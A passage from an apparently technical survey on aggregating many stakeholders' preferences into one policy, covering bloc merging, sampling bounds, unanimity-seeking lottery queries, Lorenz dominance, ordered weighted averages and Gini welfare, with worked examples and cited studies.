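Stakeholders with the same reward function get the same utility from every policy, so the operator can treat them as one bloc, record its size, and still compute the sum, product and minimum of all utilities exactly. For the three-mode controller, the sum of all million utilities is 600,000*a* + 300,000*b* + 100,000*c*. Maximizing their product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, 600,000 ln *a* + 300,000 ln *b* + 100,000 ln *c*. The minimum is the smallest of *a*, *b* and *c*, whatever the size of the blocs.

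For the sum, merging can go much further. Because utilities are linear in the occupancy measure, the average utility of all stakeholders equals the utility of one imaginary person who has the average reward function. An operator who only wants to maximize the sum can replace a million different people with this one person without changing the result. This doesn't work for the product or the minimum. The controller's average person values A at 0.6, B at 0.3 and C at 0.1, and would always run A. That policy would give 400,000 people zero utility, which can't be seen from the three averages.

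Real people rarely have identical reward functions, so merging them usually adds some error. Suppose each person's reward for every action is within 0.05 of their bloc representative's. A utility is an average of rewards, so each person's utility under any policy is also within 0.05 of the representative's. The operator's estimates of the average and minimum utility are then off by at most 0.05, and the policy that looks best by either measure is within 0.1 of the true best. Putting a few people in the wrong bloc barely changes the estimated average, but misplacing even one person can make the estimated minimum badly wrong.

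The product is sensitive to errors in utilities near zero. If the model overestimates a person's utility by 0.01, the logarithm is off by about 0.02 when the true utility is 0.50, but by 0.69 when it is 0.01.

*LoRe* (2025) models each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few basis rewards that everyone shares, instead of assigning each person to a bloc. With eight basis rewards, the operator evaluates a policy once on each and uses the weights to calculate everyone's utility. All million people still count separately, but policy evaluation, the part that takes the most compute, no longer grows with their number.

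### How many dimensions do real preferences have?

Published estimates for preferences about AI behaviour range from one dimension to 21, partly because they measure different things.

The figure of 21 comes from Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They had a language model suggest reasons for 18,319 choices between two chatbot answers. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which they merged into 230 categories. The 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, such as clarity, accuracy and conciseness, cover more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences. However, the figure counts reasons for choices and doesn't measure how much people differ, since nearly everyone may like clarity. The 1% cut-off also removes rare preferences, the ones an operator is most likely to overlook.

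*PRISM-X* (2026) derives six dimensions, including factual reliability, political neutrality and human warmth, by clustering the instructions that users wrote for an AI system. The clustering method takes the number of clusters as an input, so getting six clusters is not in itself evidence that people differ in six ways.

The lowest figure comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They fitted one reward direction for the whole population plus a personal correction for each user. They used two datasets, PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models, and a sample of 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted about 67% of new choices correctly, against 64% for the reward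 model they started from. Removing all the personal corrections changed the fitted model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On PRISM, predicting a person's choices with someone else's fitted direction worked about as well as using their own.

The method can find strong differences when they exist. For artificial users with opposed tastes, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices and personal directions predicted 91%. Eldagla and colleagues also fixed a formatting error in *LoRe*'s released code, which had stored the rejected answers as lists, so a model could recognize them by their brackets and quotation marks. After the correction, *LoRe*'s accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the starting reward model.

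An operator would be rash to treat everyone as one bloc, even though these results, taken at face value, would allow it. The model still gets a third of choices wrong, and Eldagla and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out weaker differences or ones that their method represents badly.

People also cannot show that they disagree if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers selected to express different values. Within every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression. The answers of 21 language models were much more uniform and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model produced four answers to the same question, in 60–80% of cases none expressed traditional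 values, or none expressed security values. Similar answers could therefore explain why the differences in PRISM look small. They explain less about Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues built that dataset with deliberately varied answers.

Asking people directly reveals more disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some of these participants meant expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views that they thought AI systems suppress. A bloc labelled "wants truthful answers" would therefore contain people who want different answers to the same question. About 15% of participants mentioned human-like behaviour, and 57% of them wanted it while 33% rejected it.

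Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritized an attribute favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of that attribute in the text itself. Blocs based on the priorities people state in surveys may therefore be a poor guide to which concrete behaviour their members would reward.

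### Forming blocs from limited data

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual practice is to cluster people by demographics or inferred preferences and fit one reward function per cluster. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that cluster size is hard to choose because small clusters have too little data and large ones can hide differences between their members.

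If an operator estimates each person's preferences before clustering them, the clusters depend on estimates that are rarely good when each person has answered only a few questions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) combines the two steps. It repeatedly fits a reward function to the pooled answers in each cluster and reassigns people to the clusters that fit them best. Its clusters were more reliable than those from methods that estimate individual preferences first.

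*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* avoids clusters by fitting a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the share of people who prefer each answer. This seems well suited to the sum, but it is risky for the minimum. Suppose 30% of people lose from one decision and 30% lose from another. The shares alone don't show whether the same people lose both times.

Matching totals can hide even larger errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these percentages is badly wrong about both groups, yet it correctly predicts that 50% of the population prefers A. An operator who relies on blocs should therefore test the predictions within each bloc, on choices not used to form it.

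### Working with a random sample

A random sample doesn't require any theory about how people differ. If the controller's operator asks 1,000 people which mode they value, the standard error for the 60% who value A is √(0.6 · 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. It would be almost the same with a billion stakeholders, because the error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

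This figure applies to one quantity that the operator chooses in advance. An operator who compares many policies will pick the one that does best in the sample, and that policy may do best only because the sample happens to include too many of its supporters. The sample therefore has to be accurate for all the policies at once.

For a finite list, this costs surprisingly little. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sample of *N* people misjudges a policy's average utility by more than ε to 2e^(−2*N*ε²). The probability of misjudging at least one of *K* candidate policies is at most *K* times as large. To keep it below 5%, the operator needs

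*N* ≥ ln(40*K*) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05, that is 738 people for one policy and 3,501 for a million policies.

An operator who can randomize has infinitely many policies, but comparing them by the sum of utilities only requires estimating the average reward function. A system with 50 states and two actions per state has 100 average rewards, one for each state-action pair. If each is accurate to within 0.05, so is the average utility of every policy. The same formula with *K* = 100 shows that this takes about 1,660 people, if each supplies a complete reward function.

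Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves a more general result for samples in which each answer is one person's opinion on one issue. For yes-or-no issues, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the candidate policies. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of issues for which every possible combination of answers is produced by at least one candidate. The bound doesn't depend on population size, but a chatbot that can vary its behaviour in more ways needs a larger sample.

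Sampling usually works well for the product too. Suppose the sample contains 615 people who value A, 295 who value B and 90 who value C. The split with the largest product is then 61.5% A, 29.5% B and 9% C, instead of 60%, 30% and 10%. Using the sample's split lowers the geometric mean of the million utilities by less than 0.1%.

A sample can miss small groups entirely. Suppose 500 of the million people value only a fourth mode, D. A sample of 1,000 contains none of them with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The operator would then give D no time, so those 500 people would get a utility of zero, and the product for the whole population would be zero. Qiu's guarantee for rules that add up scores assumes the scores stay within fixed limits, but the logarithm of a utility falls without limit as the utility approaches zero. The operator can set a lower limit by reserving 1% of the time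 and dividing it equally among the four modes. Everyone then gets a utility of at least 0.0025, and nobody loses more than 1% of their utility.

No such repair gives the right answer for the minimum, because the worst-off person may not be in the sample. A sample needs about 6,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500, and 950,000 if only one person in the million values D. Unanimity has the same problem. If all 1,000 people in a sample accept a policy that the operator chose beforehand, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3,000 of the million would reject it.

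Actual consultations are about this size. In August 2025, OpenAI described how it had collected views from just over 1,000 people worldwide and used them to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. Samples like these can show what most people want. But half a million people are only 0.05% of a billion users, and a random sample of 1,000 users would include none of them 61% of the time.

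If the operator knows about a small group in advance, it can sample more of the group's members and give each of them less weight in the average. Doing this for many groups soon requires a large total sample. A sample of 1,000 split equally among 50 groups has 20 people in each, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points on a question that divides a group in half.

### Finding the few stakeholders who limit the choice

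Unanimity requires some contact with everyone, but most people may only need to answer a few simple questions. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), which ARIA helped fund, studies an operator who can choose any lottery over *m* options, such as a split between the controller's modes. Each stakeholder insists on a minimum expected utility. The operator knows neither the utilities nor the minimums and can only propose a lottery to a stakeholder, who accepts or rejects it.

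Their example has three options and three stakeholders:

| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Utility of option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Utility of option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum they insist on | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders. But a lottery over the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% gives the stakeholders 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so all of them accept it.

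To learn exactly which lotteries a stakeholder accepts, the operator first proposes each option alone. Stakeholder 1 accepts options 1 and 2 and rejects option 3. The operator then mixes option 3 with option 1 and searches for the point where rejection turns into acceptance, halving the remaining range with each question. For stakeholder 1, this point is 50% option 1. If all utilities and minimums are multiples of 0.1, eight questions are enough to identify it exactly. A similar search between options 3 and 2 shows that stakeholder 1 accepts the mix only at 100% option 2. Together, the two points imply that stakeholder 1 accepts a lottery exactly when 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the probabilities of options 1 and 2. The whole procedure takes 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 questions.

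The operator can avoid asking everyone 19 questions by questioning people in detail only after they reject something. At each step, the operator proposes the lottery with the most of option 1 that satisfies all the rules learned so far, breaking ties in favour of option 2. In the example, this goes as follows:

1. With no rules yet, the operator proposes option 1 alone. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 rejects, so the operator learns stakeholder 2's rule.
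2. The next proposal is 37.5% option 1 and 62.5% option 2. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 3 rejects, so the operator learns stakeholder 3's rule.
3. The next proposal is about 29.7%, 57.8% and 12.5%. It satisfies both rules, and stakeholder 1 accepts it.

The operator needed 43 questions instead of 57 and never questioned stakeholder 1 in detail. The resulting lottery gives stakeholders 2 and 3 exactly their minimums, and listing the options in another order could have produced a different lottery. The procedure finds an acceptable lottery, which need not be a good one by any welfare function.

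### Why a few people can prove that no agreement exists

If no lottery satisfies every stakeholder, there is a small group whose members can't all be satisfied by any lottery. With two options, a lottery is just the probability of option 1, and each stakeholder accepts some interval of probabilities. If the interval that starts highest overlaps the interval that ends lowest, the highest starting point lies in everybody's interval, so that lottery satisfies everyone. If they don't overlap, no lottery satisfies both of the people who hold those two intervals.

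Helly's theorem extends this to more dimensions. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If finitely many convex sets in *d* dimensions have no point in common, then some *d* + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. The lotteries that a stakeholder accepts form a convex set, because mixing two acceptable lotteries gives another acceptable one. Lotteries over *m* options have *m* − 1 dimensions, since the last probability follows from the others. Therefore, if no lottery satisfies everyone, some group of *m* or fewer stakeholders is enough to prove it.

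For example, suppose one of the controller's stakeholders insists on at least 50% of A, another on at least 40% of B and a third on at least 20% of C. Any two of them can agree, but all three together need 110% of the time, so no policy can satisfy all million stakeholders. The theorem also covers policies for systems with many states. The occupancy measures of these policies have *D* dimensions, so if no policy satisfies everyone, the demands of at most *D* + 1 stakeholders are enough to show it. For a system with 50 states and two actions in each, that is at most 51 stakeholders.

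The theorem guarantees that such a group exists but doesn't identify its members. In the worst case, the step-by-step procedure needs on the order of *n*² accept-or-reject questions, because almost everyone may have to judge a new proposal each time it changes. Choo and colleagues therefore give a randomized version. In each round, the operator draws 16(*m* − 1)² stakeholders at random, or 64 for three options, and questions them in detail. The operator then finds a lottery that satisfies all of them, proposes it to the whole population, and doubles the weight of everyone who rejects it before the next draw. Whenever anybody rejects a proposal, at least one member of a small decisive group does too. This group's weights therefore grow quickly until one draw includes all its members.

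With *m* options and *n* stakeholders, the operator questions on the order of *m*³ log *n* people in detail, on average. For a fixed number of options, this share of the population shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. For three options and a million stakeholders, *m*³ ln *n* is about 370. Even if the bound's omitted constant were 10, the operator would question fewer than 0.4% of the people in detail. With 50 options and the same population, the expression exceeds a million, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction.

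Choo and colleagues prove that any method that is always right still needs a number of questions at least proportional to *n*, because anyone the operator never asks might reject the result. Their randomized version also takes on the order of *m* log *n* rounds, so each of the million people might have to judge dozens of proposals. In practice, most answers would probably have to come from a model of people's preferences, and its errors would affect the result. Merging people with the same reward function helps here as well, because only the one with the highest minimum matters. The guarantees also assume consistent and honest answers, although people may gain by overstating their minimums.

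If even one person rejects every lottery, unanimity is impossible, so an operator might instead look for the lottery that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, even if the operator knows everyone's utilities and minimums and every utility is 0 or 1. Their proof converts a classic hard problem, finding a group of people in a network who all know one another, into this one.

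With very few options, however, the problem is manageable, and sampling works again because the goal is a share of the population. For three options, each sampled person's rule has a straight boundary in the triangle of possible lotteries. If the sides of the triangle also count as boundaries, one of the best lotteries for the sample always lies where two boundaries cross. A sample of 2,000 people produces about two million crossings, and a computer can check them all. For ten options and 1,000 people, there could be more than 10²¹ crossings, which is too many to check.

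## Comparing policies without names: sorted utilities, Lorenz dominance and ordered weighted averages

Merging people into blocs makes a problem smaller, but almost every policy still passes the Pareto test if the blocs want different things. The three-mode controller has only three blocs, and every way of dividing its time among the modes passes. An operator can make the test much stricter by ignoring who gets which utility.

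For example, the Pareto test can't rank running only mode A above running only mode C, although A leaves 400,000 people with nothing and C leaves 900,000. But anyone who saw the two lists of utilities without the names would choose A.

### Sorting the utilities

This judgment relies on anonymity, the assumption that a policy is neither better nor worse if stakeholders trade places. Under anonymity, a policy that gives Ann 0.9 and Bob 0.1 is as good as one that gives Ann 0.1 and Bob 0.9. The sum of utilities, the minimum utility and the product of gains are all anonymous.

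Under anonymity, one can sort each policy's utilities from the worst-off stakeholder to the best-off, *u*₍₁₎ ≤ *u*₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ *u*₍ₙ₎, and compare the lists rank by rank. A policy beats another if its utility is at least as high at every rank and higher at one or more. Economists call this Suppes–Sen dominance. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (4, 2) and (1, 3). Neither Pareto-dominates the other, but after sorting, (2, 4) beats (1, 3).

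Raising somebody's utility never lowers any entry in the sorted list, so every Pareto improvement is also an improvement under the sorted test. The sorted test therefore rejects every policy that the Pareto test rejects, and usually many more.

To see how much more, suppose that all 2*n* utilities under two policies are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The first policy dominates the second by name, giving every stakeholder more utility, with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For the sorted comparison, suppose we list all 2*n* utilities from lowest to highest and label each with its policy. The first policy wins at every rank exactly when, as we count up from the lowest utility, the second policy always has at least as many labels as the first. This is the ballot problem from probability theory. If an election ends in a tie with *n* votes each, the probability that a given candidate never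 trails during the count is 1/(*n* + 1).

| Stakeholders | Chance that one given policy dominates the other, by name | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10³⁰¹ | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ | 1 in 1,000,001 |

With a million stakeholders and a million candidate policies, one can expect about a million pairs in which one policy dominates the other if each policy's utilities are sorted before comparison, but none if utilities are compared stakeholder by stakeholder.

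These odds are for policies that are equally good on average. If one policy is better overall, a larger population makes the sorted test more decisive. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under policy Y and between 0.1 and 1.1 under policy X, all independently. About 40% of people do better under Y, so with 1,000 stakeholders the chance that X dominates by name is about 1 in 10²²⁵. After sorting, the chance that X dominates is more than 98%.

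### Transfers and Lorenz dominance

Sorting doesn't always help. In the earlier example of the controller with *n* modes, each valued by a different stakeholder, the utilities always add up to 1, so no sorted list can be higher than another at one rank without being lower at some other rank. Comparing sorted lists therefore doesn't rule out even the policy that gives one person all the time.

Rejecting that policy requires a preference for equality. The usual one is the transfer principle, or Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if nothing is lost and the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Perny and colleagues illustrate it with two stakeholders. Moving 4 units improves (14, 6) to (10, 10). Combined with Pareto improvements, the principle also ranks (11, 11) above (12, 9), although their totals differ. A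 transfer of 1 turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and giving the second stakeholder 1 more unit produces (11, 11).

Nobody has to search for such chains of steps. Let *L*ₖ be the total utility of the *k* worst-off stakeholders:

*L*ₖ = *u*₍₁₎ + *u*₍₂₎ + … + *u*₍ₖ₎.

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its *L*ₖ is at least as large for every *k* and larger for at least one. Perny and colleagues cite a theorem showing that this happens exactly when some sequence of transfers and Pareto improvements leads from the worse policy to the better one. Suppes–Sen dominance implies Lorenz dominance, so Lorenz dominance between two random policies is at least as likely as Suppes–Sen dominance.

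In the controller with *n* modes, the *k* worst-off people can have at most *k*/*n* in total, and an equal split gives them exactly that for every *k*. The equal split therefore Lorenz-dominates every other split. The number of policies needed to approximate this controller's Pareto frontier grows exponentially with *n*, but only one policy is Lorenz-optimal.

The principle covers only transfers that preserve total utility. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (8, 0) and (3, 4) are both Lorenz-optimal if they are the only options, because the first has the larger total and the second the larger minimum. They regard this as a limitation, since few people who care about fairness would want (8, 0). Lorenz dominance does not determine how much total utility to give up to help the worst-off.

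### Which splits of the controller survive

In the three-mode controller, only splits with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* are undominated when sorted utilities are compared. If B runs more than A, swapping their shares gives the larger share to 600,000 people instead of 300,000, so the sorted list improves at some ranks and gets worse at none. The same kind of swap improves any split in which a smaller group's mode runs more than a larger group's.

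All the splits with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* do survive, even under Lorenz dominance. In units of 100,000 people, the total utility of the worst-off 10% is *c*, that of the worst-off 40% is *c* + 3*b*, and that of everyone is *c* + 3*b* + 6*a*. Because the shares add up to 1, the last total equals 6 − 3*b* − 5*c*. Suppose another split (*a*′, *b*′, *c*′) in the same order has totals at least as large. Then:

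- *c*′ ≥ *c*
- *c*′ + 3*b*′ ≥ *c* + 3*b*
- 5*c*′ + 3*b*′ ≤ 5*c* + 3*b*

Subtracting the second line from the third gives 4*c*′ ≤ 4*c*, so *c*′ = *c*. The last two lines then give *b*′ = *b*, so the splits are identical. A split in a different order can't dominate either, because swapping its shares would produce a dominating split in the right order.

The six possible orders of *a*, *b* and *c* divide the triangle of all splits into six equal parts, so sorting leaves one sixth of the splits. The transfer principle removes nothing more. The remaining splits range from running A all the time to equal thirds, so the operator still needs a rule to choose among them.

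### Ordered weighted averages

An ordered weighted average (OWA) multiplies each sorted utility by a weight for its rank:

*W*(π) = *w*₁*u*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*u*₍₂₎ + … + *w*ₙ*u*₍ₙ₎.

An ordered weighted average (OWA) with equal weights is the average utility, and one with all its weight on the worst-off rank is the minimum utility. An OWA favours equality if its weights are non-negative and never increase from the worst-off rank to the best-off.

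One can rewrite any OWA in terms of the totals *L*ₖ:

*W*(π) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*L*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ.

If the OWA favours equality, none of these coefficients is negative, so a Lorenz-dominating policy scores at least as high. Each *L*ₖ is also an equality-favouring OWA, with a weight of 1 on the *k* lowest ranks and 0 on the rest. One policy therefore Lorenz-dominates another exactly when it scores at least as high under every equality-favouring OWA and higher under at least one.

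In *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, Do and Usunier (2022) apply this to recommender systems and show that maximizing an OWA with strictly decreasing weights always gives a Lorenz-optimal policy. When the system can randomize, every Lorenz-optimal policy also maximizes some equality-favouring OWA.

The best-known choice of weights gives the Gini welfare function:

*w*ₖ = (2(*n* − *k*) + 1)/*n*².

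This weight is the probability that the worse-off of two people drawn at random with replacement has rank *k*. Gini welfare is therefore the expected utility of the worse-off of two such people. It also equals the average utility times (1 − the Gini index). Maximizing Gini welfare can't make everyone worse off for the sake of equality, whereas minimizing the Gini index alone can.

For the controller with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c*, both people value A with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and at least one values C with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Gini welfare is therefore 0.36*a* + 0.45*b* + 0.19*c*.

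| Split (A, B, C) | Average utility | Gini index | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.196 | 0.37 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

The best split is half A and half B, which leaves the 100,000 people who value C with nothing. So a rule that favours equality can still leave out a whole group if the group is small and helping it would take a lot of utility from the others.

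*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) describes a family of extended Gini functions, which amount to drawing a number of people at random and taking the lowest utility among them. With one draw, the best policy here is to run only A. With two or three draws it is half A and half B, and with four or more it is equal thirds of A, B and C. Changing the weights therefore gives the people who value C either nothing or a third of the time, with no compromise in between.

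This is because every OWA is linear among splits with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c*, so one of the three corners of that region is always among the best splits. The split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which maximizes the Nash product, can at most tie with the best corner. It does so when the worst-off 10%, the next 30% and the top 60% each have a third of the total weight, in which case all the surviving splits tie.

An OWA does have one large advantage over any dominance test when there is a lone dissenter. The person who profits from blackouts has a utility equal to the share of time that the controller spends in risky versions. If this share is 0.1 and the split is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), switching to the safe versions raises everyone else's utility by 0.02 but cuts the dissenter's from 0.1 to 0. The safe policy doesn't Lorenz-dominate the risky one, because the dissenter is now the worst-off person and has less than the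 previous minimum of 0.08. But Gini welfare rises by almost 0.02, because it gives any one person a weight of at most about two in a million.

### Turning the sorted sum into a linear program

Sorting causes difficulties for an optimizer, because people's ranks depend on the policy that it is still looking for. The standard solution, which Do and Usunier credit to Ogryczak and Śliwiński, calculates *L*ₖ without sorting. Choose a threshold *t*, multiply it by *k*, and subtract every stakeholder's shortfall below *t*. The largest result over all thresholds is *L*ₖ:

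*L*ₖ = maximum over *t* of [*k* · *t* − Σᵢ max(0, *t* − *u*ᵢ)].

For utilities of 9, 2 and 5 and *k* = 2, a threshold of 5 gives 10 − 3 = 7, which is the sum of the two smallest utilities. A threshold of 4 gives 8 − 2 = 6, and a threshold of 10 gives 20 − 1 − 8 − 5 = 6.

The operator can now maximize an equality-favouring OWA with one linear program. Besides the frequencies in the occupancy measure, its unknowns are a threshold *t*ₖ for each *k* and a shortfall *b*ᵢₖ for each stakeholder and threshold:

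maximize Σₖ (*w*ₖ − *w*ₖ₊₁) · (*k* · *t*ₖ − Σᵢ *b*ᵢₖ), subject to *b*ᵢₖ ≥ *t*ₖ − *J*ᵢ(π) and *b*ᵢₖ ≥ 0,

where *w*ₙ₊₁ = 0. Because no coefficient *w*ₖ − *w*ₖ₊₁ is negative, the solver has a reason to make each bracket as large as possible, which makes it equal to *L*ₖ. With weights that favoured the better-off, some coefficients would be negative and the method would fail.

With a million stakeholders and a million thresholds, the calculation would involve 10¹² shortfalls. But thresholds are needed only at ranks where the weight drops. If the operator gives everyone within each tenth of the population the same weight, ten thresholds are enough. Replacing the Gini weights with their average within each tenth raises the calculated welfare by at most 0.0025 when utilities lie between 0 and 1. The policy chosen with these averaged weights is therefore within 0.0025 of the best possible Gini welfare.

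If all million people have different reward functions, ten thresholds still require ten million shortfalls. For the controller, the operator needs only 30, because each bloc can have one shortfall per threshold, multiplied by the bloc's size. The ten-threshold version is also exact here, because every bloc is a whole number of tenths of the population.

A random sample also estimates Gini welfare more accurately than the minimum, because no single person has much weight in Gini welfare. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* writes rank-weighted welfare as an integral over the distribution of utilities. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the error in estimated Gini welfare is at most twice the largest error in the estimated share of people below any utility level. For one policy fixed in advance, a sample of 10,000 people is therefore enough to estimate Gini welfare to within 0.03 with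 95% confidence.

### When a linear program is impractical

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes a sum of rewards, one for each step. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Gini welfare can't be written as such a sum, so it has to be applied to the stakeholders' expected totals. Suppose a system serves one of two people at each step. If it alternates, each gets half the service. But at each step one of them gets nothing, so a designer who rewarded the minimum utility at each step would give alternating the same score as always serving the same person.

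Do and Usunier use an iterative method instead. In outline, each iteration does the following:

1. Calculate everyone's utility under the current policy and sort the results.
2. Give each person the weight for their rank.
3. Find the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of utilities.
4. Move the current policy, which may be randomized, a little towards that one.

The weights jump whenever two people change places in the ranking, which can prevent the method from converging to the best policy. Do and Usunier therefore smooth the welfare function so that people with nearly equal utilities get nearly equal weights, and reduce the smoothing as the method runs. Computing the smoothed weights takes on the order of *n* log *n* operations, about the same as sorting.

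They tested the method on film recommendations for 15,000 users, where the linear program would have been far too large. The method needed 50,000 iterations, ten times as many as they used for welfare functions without such jumps. On a smaller music dataset, the version without smoothing got stuck below the optimum.

If the stakeholders are interchangeable, the solution is much simpler. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems such as taxi platforms, where many drivers face the same possible situations and rewards. It proves that for a broad class of anonymous, equality-favouring welfare functions, including the Gini function and the minimum, the operator only needs to maximize the platform's own reward plus the drivers' average reward.

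The operator can assign the drivers' roles at random, so that each driver's expected utility is the average. No unequal distribution with the same average can score higher, because averaging a list of utilities over all its reorderings never lowers a welfare function of this kind. The computation can then track the number of drivers in each area instead of each driver's location. Random assignment doesn't work for the controller, because the operator can't randomly choose whether a person values A, B or C.

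### How the methods perform

Perny and colleagues show that Lorenz dominance can shrink the set of optimal policies enormously or not at all. In their Up-and-Down system with more than a million Pareto-optimal utility vectors, only two are Lorenz-optimal, the ones that divide the total as evenly as possible. In a variant with about a billion Pareto-optimal vectors, all are also Lorenz-optimal. One stakeholder is always worse off in this variant, and each unit given to that person takes two units away from the other stakeholder, so every such transfer lowers the total.

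Allowing a small error removes most of this difficulty. In the variant, two policies cover every Lorenz-optimal policy to within 10%. Perny and colleagues also generated random problems with 50 states and three objectives. Approximating the Lorenz-optimal set directly to within 5% took 5.4 seconds on average, while approximating the Pareto frontier and then filtering it took 265.7 seconds.

Michailidis and colleagues tested Lorenz dominance on the problem of planning a new transport line through a city, one grid cell at a time. They divided the cells into two to ten groups by average house price and made each group's satisfied travel demand a separate objective. Their algorithm, Lorenz Conditioned Networks, trains a neural network to imitate the best plans found so far. It adapts an earlier algorithm, Pareto Conditioned Networks, by using Lorenz dominance instead of Pareto dominance to decide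 which plans to imitate.

With ten groups in the Chinese city of Xi'an, the Pareto version ended up with more than 60 policies and the Lorenz version with fewer than ten. The Lorenz version scored 0.81 on a scaled measure of total benefit times (1 − the Gini index), against 0.43 for the Pareto version, but this measure favours the Lorenz version because it rewards equality. Hypervolume is a harder test for the Lorenz version because it rewards covering the whole Pareto frontier. The Pareto version had the larger hypervolume with two to four groups (0.93 against 0.71 with three). With ten groups, its hypervolume fell to almost zero, while the Lorenz version still reached 0.46.

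The stricter test therefore seems to help the search itself once there are many objectives. But each algorithm had only 30,000 training steps, and longer training might narrow the gap. Ten groups are also far fewer than a million stakeholders.

Michailidis and colleagues let the user choose how strict the test is. They compare policies rank by rank on λ*u* + (1 − λ)*L*, where *u* is the sorted list of utilities and *L* is the list of totals *L*ₖ. Setting λ to 1 gives Suppes–Sen dominance and setting it to 0 gives Lorenz dominance. Lowering λ can only remove policies. This could help an operator who accepts anonymity but is unsure about the transfer principle.

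With thousands of individual stakeholders, researchers have usually maximized a welfare function directly. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) simulated friend recommendations for 13,000 Twitter users. They maximized the sum of a concave transformation of each person's utility, which also guarantees a Lorenz-optimal result. Compared with maximizing total utility, their most egalitarian setting raised the combined utility of the worst-off 10% from 120 to 280 but lowered total utility from about 17,000 to 6,400.

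The other 90% thus lost about 67 units for every unit that the worst-off 10% gained. Lorenz dominance doesn't rank the two policies, because one has the larger total and the other is better for the worst-off. Do and colleagues leave the choice to whoever runs the system.

Some recent work uses Gini welfare only to evaluate results. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a method for learning a set of policies from several teachers' preferences. On a simulated robot with two teachers, its best compromise policy had higher Gini welfare than that of an earlier method. The paper treats the choice of welfare function as a normative question that the method doesn't settle.

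### What sorting leaves out

Sorting utilities only makes sense if one person's 0.4 means the same as another's. Do and colleagues call such comparisons critical to their approach and note that real systems observe only proxies such as clicks and likes. The choice of scale can change the result even when nothing about the people changes. If the operator measured the utility of the people who value C on a scale three times as large, Gini welfare would be highest at about 43% A, 43% B and 14% C, rather than at a mix with no C. The product of gains would still select 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. An operator who can't defend a common scale needs a rule that works without one, such as those based on rankings or veto rights.

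Anonymous comparisons also leave out what people are entitled to. Suppose the 100,000 people who value C paid for the controller under a contract that promises them 10% of its time. The sorted list doesn't include the contract, so the Gini function still gives them nothing. The operator can add the promise as a constraint before optimizing, but somebody has to decide which claims justify a constraint.

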